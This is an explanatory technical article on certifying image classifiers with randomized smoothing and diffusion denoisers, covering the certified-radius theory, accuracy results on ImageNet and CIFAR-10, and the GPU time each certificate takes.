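# The Compute Cost of Certifying Image Classifiers with Diffusion Denoisers

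## What does randomized smoothing guarantee, and why does it need thousands of model runs?

Certified robustness is the study of proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a machine-learning model's answer. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Randomized smoothing, a common way to obtain such a proof for a large classifier, classifies many noisy copies of an image and answers with the most common label. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) introduced a variant called diffusion denoised smoothing (DDS), in which a diffusion model (a network that learns to recover images from noise) cleans each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labels it. Both methods take a lot of compute because the proof for a single image requires thousands of model runs.

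### Defences that have survived so far, and defences with a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier answer wrongly. It can be too faint for a person to notice. The usual measure of its size is the ℓ2 (Euclidean) norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, perturbations with a norm of at most 0.5 are very small, yet Carlini and colleagues note that modern classifiers often drop to nearly 0% accuracy against them.

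Most defences are empirical. Their designers run known attacks and report the remaining accuracy, which a better attack can later lower. One example is diffusion purification, which uses a diffusion model to clean a possibly tampered image before classification. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) trace its record on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. The original evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy under attack. Two later evaluations reported about 46%, and another, which held the diffusion model's randomness fixed, reported 16.8%. Researchers still dispute how an evaluation should treat that randomness, but even 46% is about a third lower than the original result.

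A certified defence proves that the label stays the same everywhere within a region around the input, whatever method the attacker uses. One way to prove this is to analyse the network layer by layer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) notes that this exact verification requires access to the model's architecture and parameters and is typically limited to smaller models. Randomized smoothing needs only the model's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or design.

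### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The form of the guarantee now in general use comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They start from a base classifier f, which can be any function from images to labels. To an image x they add Gaussian noise ε: every pixel value receives its own random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level. The smoothed classifier g then returns the label that f is most likely to give to the noisy image:

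g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Write pA for the probability of the most likely label and pB for that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same label for every image within ℓ2 distance R of x, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, below which that share of the area lies. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. A large radius therefore requires both strong noise and a near-unanimous vote, but strong noise makes images harder to classify, which makes such a vote less likely.

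In practice nearly everyone uses a shorter formula. All labels other than the winner share a probability of 1 − pA, so pB cannot exceed that amount. Putting 1 − pA in place of pB gives

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

which is positive only if pA is above one half. Little is lost by this, because Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes missing from the winner typically go to a single runner-up anyway.

The formula can bound the network's behaviour without containing anything about the network because it assumes the worst case. The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, with a share pA of the cloud in the region that f labels A. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud by δ. This moves the most of the cloud out of region A if all the other labels lie at the far end of the cloud in the direction of the shift, behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the original cloud to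 keep its share pA, that boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The vote tips when the centre of the shifted cloud reaches the boundary, which happens when the length of δ equals σΦ⁻¹(pA). Any real classifier does at least as well as this worst case, so the radius holds for all of them. It also holds if f is random, and f may be a chain of several models, such as a denoiser followed by a classifier.

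Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone. A particular network can still be much more robust than its certificate shows. They constructed a base classifier whose smoothed version never changes its label, even though the formula gives a radius arbitrarily close to zero. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the certificate sound but not complete. It rules out any attack within the radius, but the lack of a certificate does not show that an attack exists.

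### Why the vote has to be sampled

The guarantee depends on pA, the share of noisy copies of an image that the network assigns to class A. A formula gives pA for a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat, but nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, because the region that the network assigns to a class lies in a space of many thousands of dimensions and has no usable description. pA therefore has to be estimated by running the network on many random noisy copies and recording the label each time. Each new image needs its own runs, since the labels for one image carry no information about pA for another. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 images from ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor at 100,000 noisy copies per image.

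Cohen and colleagues gave two procedures, and the difference between them matters for any statement about cost.

Prediction returns only a label. The procedure runs the base classifier on n noisy copies, counts the labels and compares the two most frequent ones. It then uses a statistical test to check whether two equally likely labels could plausibly have produced so uneven a count. If so, it abstains and returns no label. At the usual setting, it abstains on a split of 60 to 40 but returns a label on a split of 70 to 30. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found abstention on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, because g mislabels most of the images on which the 100-copy version abstained. Prediction therefore needs few model runs on ordinary images, but an attacker can still exploit abstention by finding a perturbation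 that brings the vote close to even. Such an attack doesn't change g's label, but the procedure often fails to return it.

Certification returns a radius as well, and goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Draw a new and much larger batch of N noise samples and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
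4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 uses a fresh batch because the winning label's share of the first vote tends to be higher than its true probability, so reusing those votes would bias the estimate upward. Step 3 usually uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard bound for proportions. It is the smallest value of pA under which a count this high would not be too surprising.

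Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that 9,000 of 10,000 noise samples receive the candidate label. The lower bound on the label's true share is then about 0.89, and the certified radius is about 0.61. The same 90% share from only 100 samples would give a radius of about 0.38, because the true share could be much lower. Certification uses thousands of runs to avoid this loss of radius. Carlini and colleagues draw 10,000 noise samples per image on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives 10,000 to 100,000 as the usual range for a tight bound.

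### What 99.9% confidence means

The confidence level accounts for randomness in the noise samples. For any one image, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the samples produce a radius that is too large, so someone who certifies 1,000 images should expect at most one false certificate. If the bound on pA is correct, no perturbation inside the radius changes the label of g, so the 0.1% is not the share of attacks that succeed.

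*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on deterministic certificates, argues that even this small remaining chance of error rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that a stricter confidence level would require far more noise samples. The first point is fair where absolute proof is required, but the second looks overstated. In the example above, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% with the same 10,000 votes lowers the radius from about 0.61 to about 0.60. Cohen and colleagues also found that their ImageNet results were not very sensitive to the confidence level.

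A more serious limit, which Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*, is that the certificate bounds the distance to the nearest change of label but does not show that the label is right. A classifier that gave every image the same label with probability 0.75 would be certified on every image and be useless. A certificate also cannot show whether someone has already tampered with the image.

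Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at radius r, which is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. An abstention counts as a failure. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues, which used 100,000 noise samples per image, show the trade-off that the noise level controls.

| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
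|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The r = 0 column shows accuracy with no attack. The zeros appear because a finite number of noise samples limits the radius that can be certified at each noise level, however good the classifier is.

### How small the radii are

A standard ImageNet input is 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 who spreads it evenly can change each number by about 0.0013. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and on that scale the change is about a third of one step, which is too small for anyone to see.

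The same budget is visible when it is concentrated on a few pixels. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. These figures assume that only one of a pixel's three colour values changes. At radius 0.5 the changes are half as large, so an attacker could turn one black pixel dark red by raising its red value about 127 steps, or shift one colour value in each of ten pixels by 40 steps.

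The certified region therefore includes some noticeable changes and leaves out many imperceptible ones. A change of 1/255 to every value in the image is invisible but has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, three times the radius of 0.5 at which papers most often compare methods. Cullen and colleagues say that certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible perturbations. They add that the certificate is unlikely to cover rotating or shifting a picture, which can move it far in ℓ2 distance.

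### Why ordinary classifiers fail on the noise

At σ = 0.5, the noise added to one ImageNet picture has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, nearly 400 times that of an adversarial perturbation with norm 0.5. One way to understand why smoothing works is that the much larger random change masks the deliberate one. But as Cohen and colleagues explain, the sets of natural and heavily noised photographs barely overlap, so a classifier trained only on clean pictures has seen no examples of the inputs that smoothing gives it.

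The theorem still applies to such a classifier, but it certifies few images correctly, because the votes are spread over many labels or go mostly to a wrong one, and pA for the correct label falls below one half. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports 4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 on ImageNet for a smoothed off-the-shelf ResNet-50, a common network of moderate size, and 52% for the version trained on noisy images. More recently, Lin and colleagues found that at σ = 0.5, smoothing a classifier without noise training gave 0.4% accuracy on ImageNet even at radius 0, where random guessing would score 0.1%. With noise training, accuracy was 56.5%.

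One remedy is to train the base classifier on noisy images. Lin and colleagues note that this training takes more compute, can lower accuracy on clean images, and means an existing classifier can't be used without retraining. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy falls when the noise used in training differs from the noise used in certification, so each noise level needs its own classifier.

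The alternative, which Salman and colleagues called denoised smoothing, is to leave the classifier unchanged and remove the noise before classification. Adding a denoiser raised their unmodified ResNet-50's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 31%, or to 33% when they could use the classifier's internals to train the denoiser. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise of a known strength, which is far easier than finding or undoing the attacker's perturbation. However, Salman and colleagues still had to train a separate denoiser for every noise level.

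## How does a pretrained diffusion model turn an ordinary classifier into a certified one?

### The custom denoisers of 2020

The certificates from denoised smoothing depend on how often the classifier gives a denoised copy the same label as the clean image, so Salman and colleagues tried different training objectives for the denoiser. Image denoisers are usually trained to minimise mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the denoised image and those of the original. Their alternative, the stability objective, penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the denoised copy differently from the clean image.

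The ImageNet denoisers were first trained to reduce pixel error and then fine-tuned for stability, because training for stability from scratch would have taken too much compute. The fine-tuned denoisers left strange artefacts in images but gave higher certified accuracy than denoisers trained only to reduce pixel error.

Fine-tuning the denoiser for stability requires gradients from the classifier, which show how the denoiser should change its output. Salman and colleagues reached 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 with access to the classifier's internals, and 31% when they treated the classifier as closed and took gradients from a different network. Because the drop in accuracy was small, the method could also work on models that nobody outside a company can inspect. The researchers used it to certify answers from four commercial image-recognition services (Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai),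 although their budget limited them to 100 noise samples per image.

Classifiers trained on noisy images still did much better, with 39% against 14% at radius 1.0. The denoiser also took a long time to train. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the two training stages together took about 51 hours on four V100 GPUs for each noise level.

### What a diffusion model learns

Researchers developed diffusion models to generate pictures, but the training task is denoising. Training takes a clean image x, picks a timestep t at random (usually from 1 to 1,000) and produces a noisy version:

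xₜ = √αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The factor αₜ, which papers on diffusion often write as ᾱₜ, comes from a fixed schedule. It falls from close to 1 at the first timestep, where the image is almost clean, to near 0 at the last, where the image is almost all noise. The image's contribution shrinks as the noise grows, so the pixel values stay in roughly the same range.

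The network receives xₜ and t and has to output the noise ε. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), which made this recipe popular, describes the objective as similar to denoising at many noise scales at once. A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture, because the equation above can be solved for x. If ε̂ is the network's output, the estimate of the clean image is

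x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − αₜ) · ε̂) / √αₜ

A diffusion model usually generates a picture by starting from pure noise, estimating the clean image, mixing that estimate with slightly less noise than before, and repeating the cycle hundreds of times. Diffusion denoised smoothing makes the estimate only once.

### From a noisy copy to a vote

Smoothing and diffusion training both use Gaussian noise, but they combine it with the image differently. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and produces x + δ, where δ has standard deviation σ. A diffusion model expects an image that has shrunk by the factor √αₜ. Carlini and colleagues reconcile the two by multiplying the smoothed copy by √αₜ. The image part then has the right strength, and the noise part has standard deviation √αₜ · σ. For this to equal the √(1 − αₜ) that the network expects, the timestep must satisfy

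σ² = (1 − αₜ) / αₜ

which is the same as αₜ = 1/(1 + σ²). Since αₜ falls steadily as t rises, each noise level corresponds to one timestep, and a simple search finds it where no closed formula exists. The full method is as follows:

1. For the chosen noise level σ, find the matching timestep t*. This has to be done only once, because t* is the same for every image.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
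3. Multiply the result by √αₜ at the timestep t*.
4. Run the diffusion network once and compute the estimate x̂ of the clean image.
5. Classify x̂ and record the label.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every noise sample, then compute the lower bound on pA and the radius as in ordinary randomized smoothing.

Papers on certification state σ and the radius for pixel values from 0 to 1, but the diffusion models used here expect values from −1 to 1. The second range is twice as wide, so noise with standard deviation σ on the first range has standard deviation 2σ on the second.

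For σ = 0.5, the noise level on the wider range is 1.0, and the formula gives αₜ = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. In the standard linear schedule, where the variance added at each step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, αₜ reaches 0.5 at about step 260. The same calculation gives αₜ = 0.8 and a timestep of about 145 for σ = 0.25, and αₜ = 0.2 and a timestep of about 396 for σ = 1.0.

For example, a pixel value of 0.8 becomes 0.6 on the wider range. If the noise drawn for it is +1.0, or one standard deviation, the noisy value is 1.6. Multiplying by √0.5 gives about 1.13, which goes into the network with the rest of the image. If the network correctly estimates the noise as 1.0, the formula for x̂ returns the original 0.6. If it estimates 0.9, the formula returns 0.7, which is 0.85 on the ordinary 0 to 1 range.

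The certified radius must be converted back to the original pixel range. If the winning class gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes, the radius is about 1.22 on the wider range. Carlini and colleagues halve such radii before reporting them, which gives 0.61, the same as σΦ⁻¹(lower bound) with σ = 0.5.

None of this affects the proof, because the scaling, the diffusion network and the classifier are all part of the base classifier. A poor denoiser causes wrong or divided votes, which lead to smaller radii and more abstentions, but it can't make a certificate false. The same is true of a mistake in the timestep. Someone who forgot to double σ in the example would use αₜ = 0.8 and run the network at a timestep meant for half the actual noise. The votes would be less reliable, but the resulting radius would still hold as long as the formula used the σ of the noise actually added.

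Stopping after one denoiser pass saves a great deal of computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the full iterative process takes computation proportional to t*. At σ = 0.5, that process would take about 260 passes per noise sample, or 2.6 million for an image with 10,000 noise samples. Carlini and colleagues also found that standard classifiers recognise the result of a single pass more reliably than that of the full random chain, although other multi-step methods can do better than a single pass.

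### Accuracy on ImageNet

Carlini and colleagues used a public 552-million-parameter model from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) as the denoiser. The model is unconditional, meaning it receives no class label for the picture. The classifier was the large version of *BEiT* (2021), with 305 million parameters and 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They certified 1,000 randomly chosen test images with 10,000 noise samples each, at three noise levels.

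| Noise level σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

With even the weakest noise, accuracy on unattacked images falls from 88.6% to 82.8%. Some of that loss may come from lower resolution, since the 88.6% is for 512 × 512-pixel images and the certified images are 224 × 224.

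Other papers quote the highest result in each column: 71.1% at radius 0.5, 54.3% at 1.0, 38.1% at 1.5, 29.5% at 2.0 and 13.1% at 3.0. Taking the best noise level for each radius is customary, but no single smoothed classifier achieves all five figures. Anyone who deploys the method has to choose σ beforehand. Choosing 0.5 over 0.25, for example, lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 3.3 points but makes certification possible at radii 1.0 and 1.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), who still build their base classifiers with diffusion denoisers, call this trade-off a fundamental limitation of using one noise level for all inputs in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*.

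The next table compares these figures with those of the custom denoisers and with the best that Carlini and colleagues list for earlier classifiers trained specifically for smoothing.

| Certified accuracy on ImageNet | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Best earlier classifier trained for smoothing | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
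| Custom denoiser, unmodified ResNet-50 | 33% | 14% | 6% | – | – |

The improvement is large at small radii. Two off-the-shelf models beat every specially trained classifier by 14 percentage points at radius 0.5 and by nearly 10 at radius 1.0. They beat the custom denoisers by 38 points at radius 0.5. The paper's abstract reports a gain of only 30 points over denoised smoothing, but that figure matches the gain over a different baseline, a 2021 method by Lee that already used a diffusion-type model as the denoiser and reached 41%. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Lee's results were lower because the diffusion models of the time weren't good enough.

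The advantage disappears at larger radii. The table in Carlini and colleagues' paper lists slightly higher figures for an earlier method at radii 1.5 and 2.0, although they write that their method outperforms specially trained classifiers up to radius 2. These small differences could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test images each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Their method's 10-point deficit at radius 3.0 is too large to explain that way.

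Their explanation is that diffusion models tend to invent content when the noise is very strong. At σ = 1.0, so little of the picture remains that the network may fill in features of another class, and the classifier then votes for that class. The number of noise samples may also contribute. Certifying a radius of 3.0 at σ = 1.0 allows at most 3 of 10,000 votes to be for other classes, compared with about 100 of the 100,000 votes that Cohen and colleagues used for their ImageNet results.

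### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser?

The diffusion approach and the custom denoisers differ in several ways in the ImageNet comparison. The diffusion model is far larger than the network Salman and colleagues trained, and BEiT is a much stronger classifier than a ResNet-50. BEiT also learned from more data, because it was trained on ImageNet-22K, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, before its final training on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Two CIFAR-10 experiments by Carlini and colleagues help separate these effects.

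The first question is whether a denoiser works better if it is trained only on the noise strength that smoothing uses. Diffusion models learn to remove noise of every strength, but smoothing needs only one at a time. An experiment compared seven diffusion models that differed only in the noise levels used in training. Each model denoised test images with added noise in one pass, and the experiment measured an off-the-shelf classifier's accuracy on the results.

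| Noise levels in training | Accuracy at σ = 0.25 | Accuracy at σ = 0.5 | Accuracy at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range, far above 1.0 | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

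These figures are the average share of noisy copies that receive the correct label, not certified accuracies. The two are closely related because an image's certificate depends on that share.

The specialists are much less accurate away from their own noise level. The model trained only at σ = 0.25 drops to 16.2% at σ = 0.5, where guessing among ten classes would score 10%. More surprisingly, the specialists are also less accurate than the ordinary diffusion model at the level they trained for, with 60.1% against 72.3% at σ = 0.5. Adding the two other noise levels to training closes most of that gap, alone bringing accuracy to 68.1%. Extending the range to very strong noise, beyond σ = 1.0, adds little, gaining 0.7 points at σ = 0.5 and losing 1.2 at σ = 1.0.

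The broad training that lets a diffusion model generate pictures also makes it a better denoiser at a fixed noise level, with no change to the network itself. The experiment doesn't show why, but the finding helps explain a puzzling ImageNet result, in which a denoiser that had never received feedback from a classifier did far better than denoisers fine-tuned to work with one.

The second experiment keeps the diffusion model and changes the classifier. It compares a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10, with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. The Wide-ResNet has 95.2% ordinary accuracy and 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while the transformer has 97.9% and 63.0%. The gap grows from 2.7 points on clean images to 7.3 points after noise and denoising. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's greater tolerance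 for the differences between denoised and natural images, and they could narrow the gap by fine-tuning the Wide-ResNet on denoised images.

The custom denoisers had reached 41% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. The diffusion model did much better even with the weaker classifier, although that classifier, a Wide-ResNet, was not the network that Salman and colleagues had certified. The denoiser therefore appears to account for more of the improvement on CIFAR-10 than the classifier does. Neither experiment shows how much each contributed to the 38-point gain on ImageNet, where the change of classifier, from a ResNet-50 to BEiT, is larger.

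### What "for free" covers

The paper's title describes robustness "for free", which is accurate in that users don't have to train anything. Both networks are public, and Carlini and colleagues report their ImageNet results without changing a parameter in either. Users can change the noise level by changing the timestep, without a new denoiser, so Carlini and colleagues point out that they could have tested more than the usual three levels. Users can also switch to a better classifier without a new denoiser.

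Training the diffusion model took far more compute than training a custom denoiser. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* reports 916 V100-days for a class-conditional model at 256 × 256 pixels, or about two and a half years on one processor. An unconditional model at that resolution trained for about as many iterations with the same batch size. Salman and colleagues trained their custom denoiser in 51 hours on four processors, or 8.5 V100-days, roughly a hundredth as much. Users don't have to train the diffusion model themselves because its developers already trained it for image generation and released it.

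Running the method still takes a lot of compute, because each of the thousands of noise samples behind a certificate passes through a 552-million-parameter denoiser as well as the classifier. *LipNeXt* calls the compute needed for smoothing prohibitive even without a denoiser, and Zargarbashi and colleagues consider smoothing often too computationally demanding to deploy at 2,000 model runs per input. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 runs for each ImageNet certificate, with both networks in every run.

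## How much GPU time does one certificate take?

Certifying one ImageNet image with 10,000 noise samples takes about four to eight minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, or on the similar A800. The denoiser takes most of that time. The published timings look less consistent at first, partly because one can be read as either eight minutes or four hours.

### Counting the passes

DDS and the methods that build on it all run a denoiser and a classifier many times. Their cost depends on how often each network runs and how long one pass takes. Besides the number of noise samples N, three choices affect the count. A method can denoise each noise sample in a chain of b steps instead of one. It can run K separate chains on the same noise sample and let the resulting labels vote. It can also add a little noise to each denoised image m times and show the classifier all m copies. This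 gives

denoiser passes = N × K × b

classifier passes = N × K × m

GPU time = denoiser passes × time per denoiser pass + classifier passes × time per classifier pass

In DDS, K, b and m are all 1, so 10,000 noise samples require 10,000 passes through each network. The first batch of 100 noisy copies, used to pick the candidate label, adds 1%. The noise level does not appear in the formula, because a denoiser pass takes the same time at every timestep. An image takes the same GPU time whether the procedure abstains or certifies a large radius.

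With the full random chain of about 260 steps at σ = 0.5, a four-minute certificate would take about 17 hours.

### Timings on ImageNet

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which adds local votes to DDS, gives the clearest breakdown. On one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, denoising 10,000 noisy copies once each took 553 seconds, and classifying the results with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. That is 55 milliseconds per denoiser pass and 1.1 milliseconds per classifier pass, so the denoiser took 98% of the time.

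Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, timed DDS as a baseline for a competing method. Certifying one image took 3 minutes 52 seconds on one A800, or 23 milliseconds per noise sample for the denoiser and classifier together. The classifier was a vision transformer with about 90 million parameters. Theirs is the fastest of the unambiguous timings, even though they had no reason to make DDS look fast. The slowest method they timed, which uses several denoising steps and votes, took over 52 minutes per image.

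Two other papers give times that are harder to convert to GPU time, because it is unclear how they divided the work among GPUs. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) reports about five minutes per image, with eight V100 GPUs per run. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) reports about four minutes with eight RTX 3090s in parallel. These times equal about five and four GPU-minutes per certificate if each GPU certified its own images, or 40 and 32 if all eight worked on the same image. Either arrangement is possible, since noise samples are independent and any number of GPUs can share them. The RTX 3090 uses nearly the same chip as the A6000, but the A6000's 9.4 minutes falls between 4 and 32, so it doesn't show which arrangement the 2024 paper used.

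### What "1.5 seconds per image" means

Carlini and colleagues give the latency of their combined denoiser and classifier as 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 at a batch size of 32. A GPU processes images in batches, and the sentence doesn't make clear whether the 1.5 seconds covers one noisy copy or a whole batch. The two readings give very different certificates:

- At 1.5 seconds per noisy copy, 10,000 copies take 15,000 seconds, or 4.2 hours.
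- At 1.5 seconds per batch of 32, the 10,000 copies make 313 batches and take about 470 seconds, or 7.8 minutes.

The second reading, per batch, is almost certainly correct, although the first is more literal. The A800 is an A100 with slower links to other GPUs, which don't affect a job on a single card. If the figure were per copy, Carlini and colleagues' system would be 65 times slower than the one Lei and colleagues timed on an A800. If it is per batch, their system is only twice as slow, which differences in classifier and software could explain.

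On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues report a throughput of 825 images per second on an A100. At that speed, the 100,000 noise samples they use for each certificate take 121 seconds. Lei and colleagues report 52 seconds for DDS on the same dataset, so the two papers again differ by about a factor of two.

A third reading, that 1.5 seconds is the time for a complete certificate, is impossible. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) puts one pass of this type of diffusion model at 1,120 billion arithmetic operations for a 256 × 256 image. Ten thousand passes would take an A100 at least 36 seconds, even at its advertised peak of 312 trillion operations per second, which real programs rarely approach.

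| ImageNet, N = 10,000 | GPU | Classifier | Time per certificate | Time per noise sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | A800 | Vision transformer, 90M parameters | 3.9 min | 23 ms |
| Carlini and colleagues, read per batch | A100 | BEiT-large, 305M parameters | 7.8 min | 47 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues | RTX A6000 | ResNet-50 | 9.4 min | 56 ms |

CIFAR-10 certificates usually take less time than ImageNet ones, despite using ten times as many noise samples. The images are only 32 × 32 pixels, and the denoiser that Carlini and colleagues use for them has 50 million parameters instead of 552 million. Zhang and colleagues measured 97 seconds per CIFAR-10 certificate on the A6000. Denoising took 90 of those seconds, or 0.9 milliseconds per pass, about a sixtieth of the time for an ImageNet pass on the same GPU. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified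 Robustness* reports about nine minutes per CIFAR-10 image on older RTX 2080 Ti cards.

### What the denoiser adds to the bill

Ordinary randomized smoothing, which uses a classifier trained on noisy images and no denoiser, took Lei and colleagues 1 minute 20 seconds per ImageNet image. That time covers 100,000 noise samples, or 0.8 milliseconds per sample. DDS took 3 minutes 52 seconds for 10,000 samples, or 23 milliseconds per sample. DDS therefore took about three times as long per image, but 29 times as long per noise sample.

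Two other figures for smoothing without a denoiser are similar. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) reports 8.75 hours on two RTX 2080 Ti cards to certify 500 ImageNet images with one ResNet-50, or 126 GPU-seconds per image. *RRISE* estimates 1,500 hours for 50,000 images, or 108 seconds per image. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, both are close to one millisecond per copy.

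DDS is practical on ImageNet because its users draw a tenth as many noise samples as Cohen and colleagues did. Each sample takes 29 times as much GPU time, but a certificate takes only about three times as much.

### How much of the time is the classifier's?

Zhang and colleagues measured the 11 seconds for a ResNet-50, a fairly small network. Carlini and colleagues used BEiT-large but give only a combined time for it and the denoiser, so BEiT-large's share has to be estimated from the amount of arithmetic involved.

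Hugging Face's *Model card for beitv2_large_patch16_224.in1k_ft_in22k*, which describes a close relative of BEiT-large, lists 61.6 billion multiply-accumulates per image at 224 × 224 pixels. A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Some papers count it as one operation and others as two, so this figure is hard to compare exactly with the denoiser's 1,120 billion operations. BEiT-large accounts for about 5% of the combined arithmetic if the denoiser's figure counts each multiply-accumulate as one operation, and about 10% if it counts each as two.

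Those shares assume small input images. According to Zhang and colleagues, Carlini and colleagues ran BEiT at 512 × 512, which would mean enlarging every denoised image before classification. BEiT divides its input into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so it would process 1,024 patches instead of 196. Most of its work grows in proportion to the number of patches, but the part that compares every patch with every other grows with its square. BEiT would therefore need roughly 360 billion multiply-accumulates per image, and the classifier's share of the arithmetic would rise to between 24% and 39%, compared with the 2% measured for a ResNet-50.

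GPU time is not exactly proportional to the amount of arithmetic. A ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion multiply-accumulates, less than 1% of the denoiser's work by either way of counting, yet it took 2% of the time. The estimate for BEiT is therefore rough, but it shows that the denoiser accounts for a much larger share of the time with a small classifier than with a large one at high resolution.

The difference in classifiers also accounts for some of the twofold gap between the A100 and A800 timings. Replacing the 90-million-parameter classifier with BEiT at 512 × 512 would add about 30% to 60% to the arithmetic, which would raise the A800 time from just under four minutes to five or six. The A100 time is 7.8 minutes, so the rest of the gap must have other causes.

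A GPU time and an accuracy quoted together should come from the same system. The DDS version that took 3 minutes 52 seconds reached 61.0% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and the ResNet-50 version that Zhang and colleagues tested reached 49.0%. The often-quoted 71.1% comes from the system with BEiT-large, for which the best available time is 7.8 minutes.

### Hardware, batch size and precision

The choice of GPU has a large effect on the time. The A6000 took 2.4 times as long as the A800. The two runs used slightly different classifiers, but that accounts for little of the gap because the denoiser took most of the time in both.

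Batch size affects GPU time because a GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel, and a small batch can leave some idle. Carlini and colleagues used batches of 32 on ImageNet, and Lei and colleagues used 100. For ordinary smoothing, Lei and colleagues could fit 4,000 noisy images in a batch, since a classifier alone needs much less memory. A larger batch probably helps a big diffusion model less than a small classifier, because even 32 images require a lot of computation in a big model. Neither paper reports a test of this.

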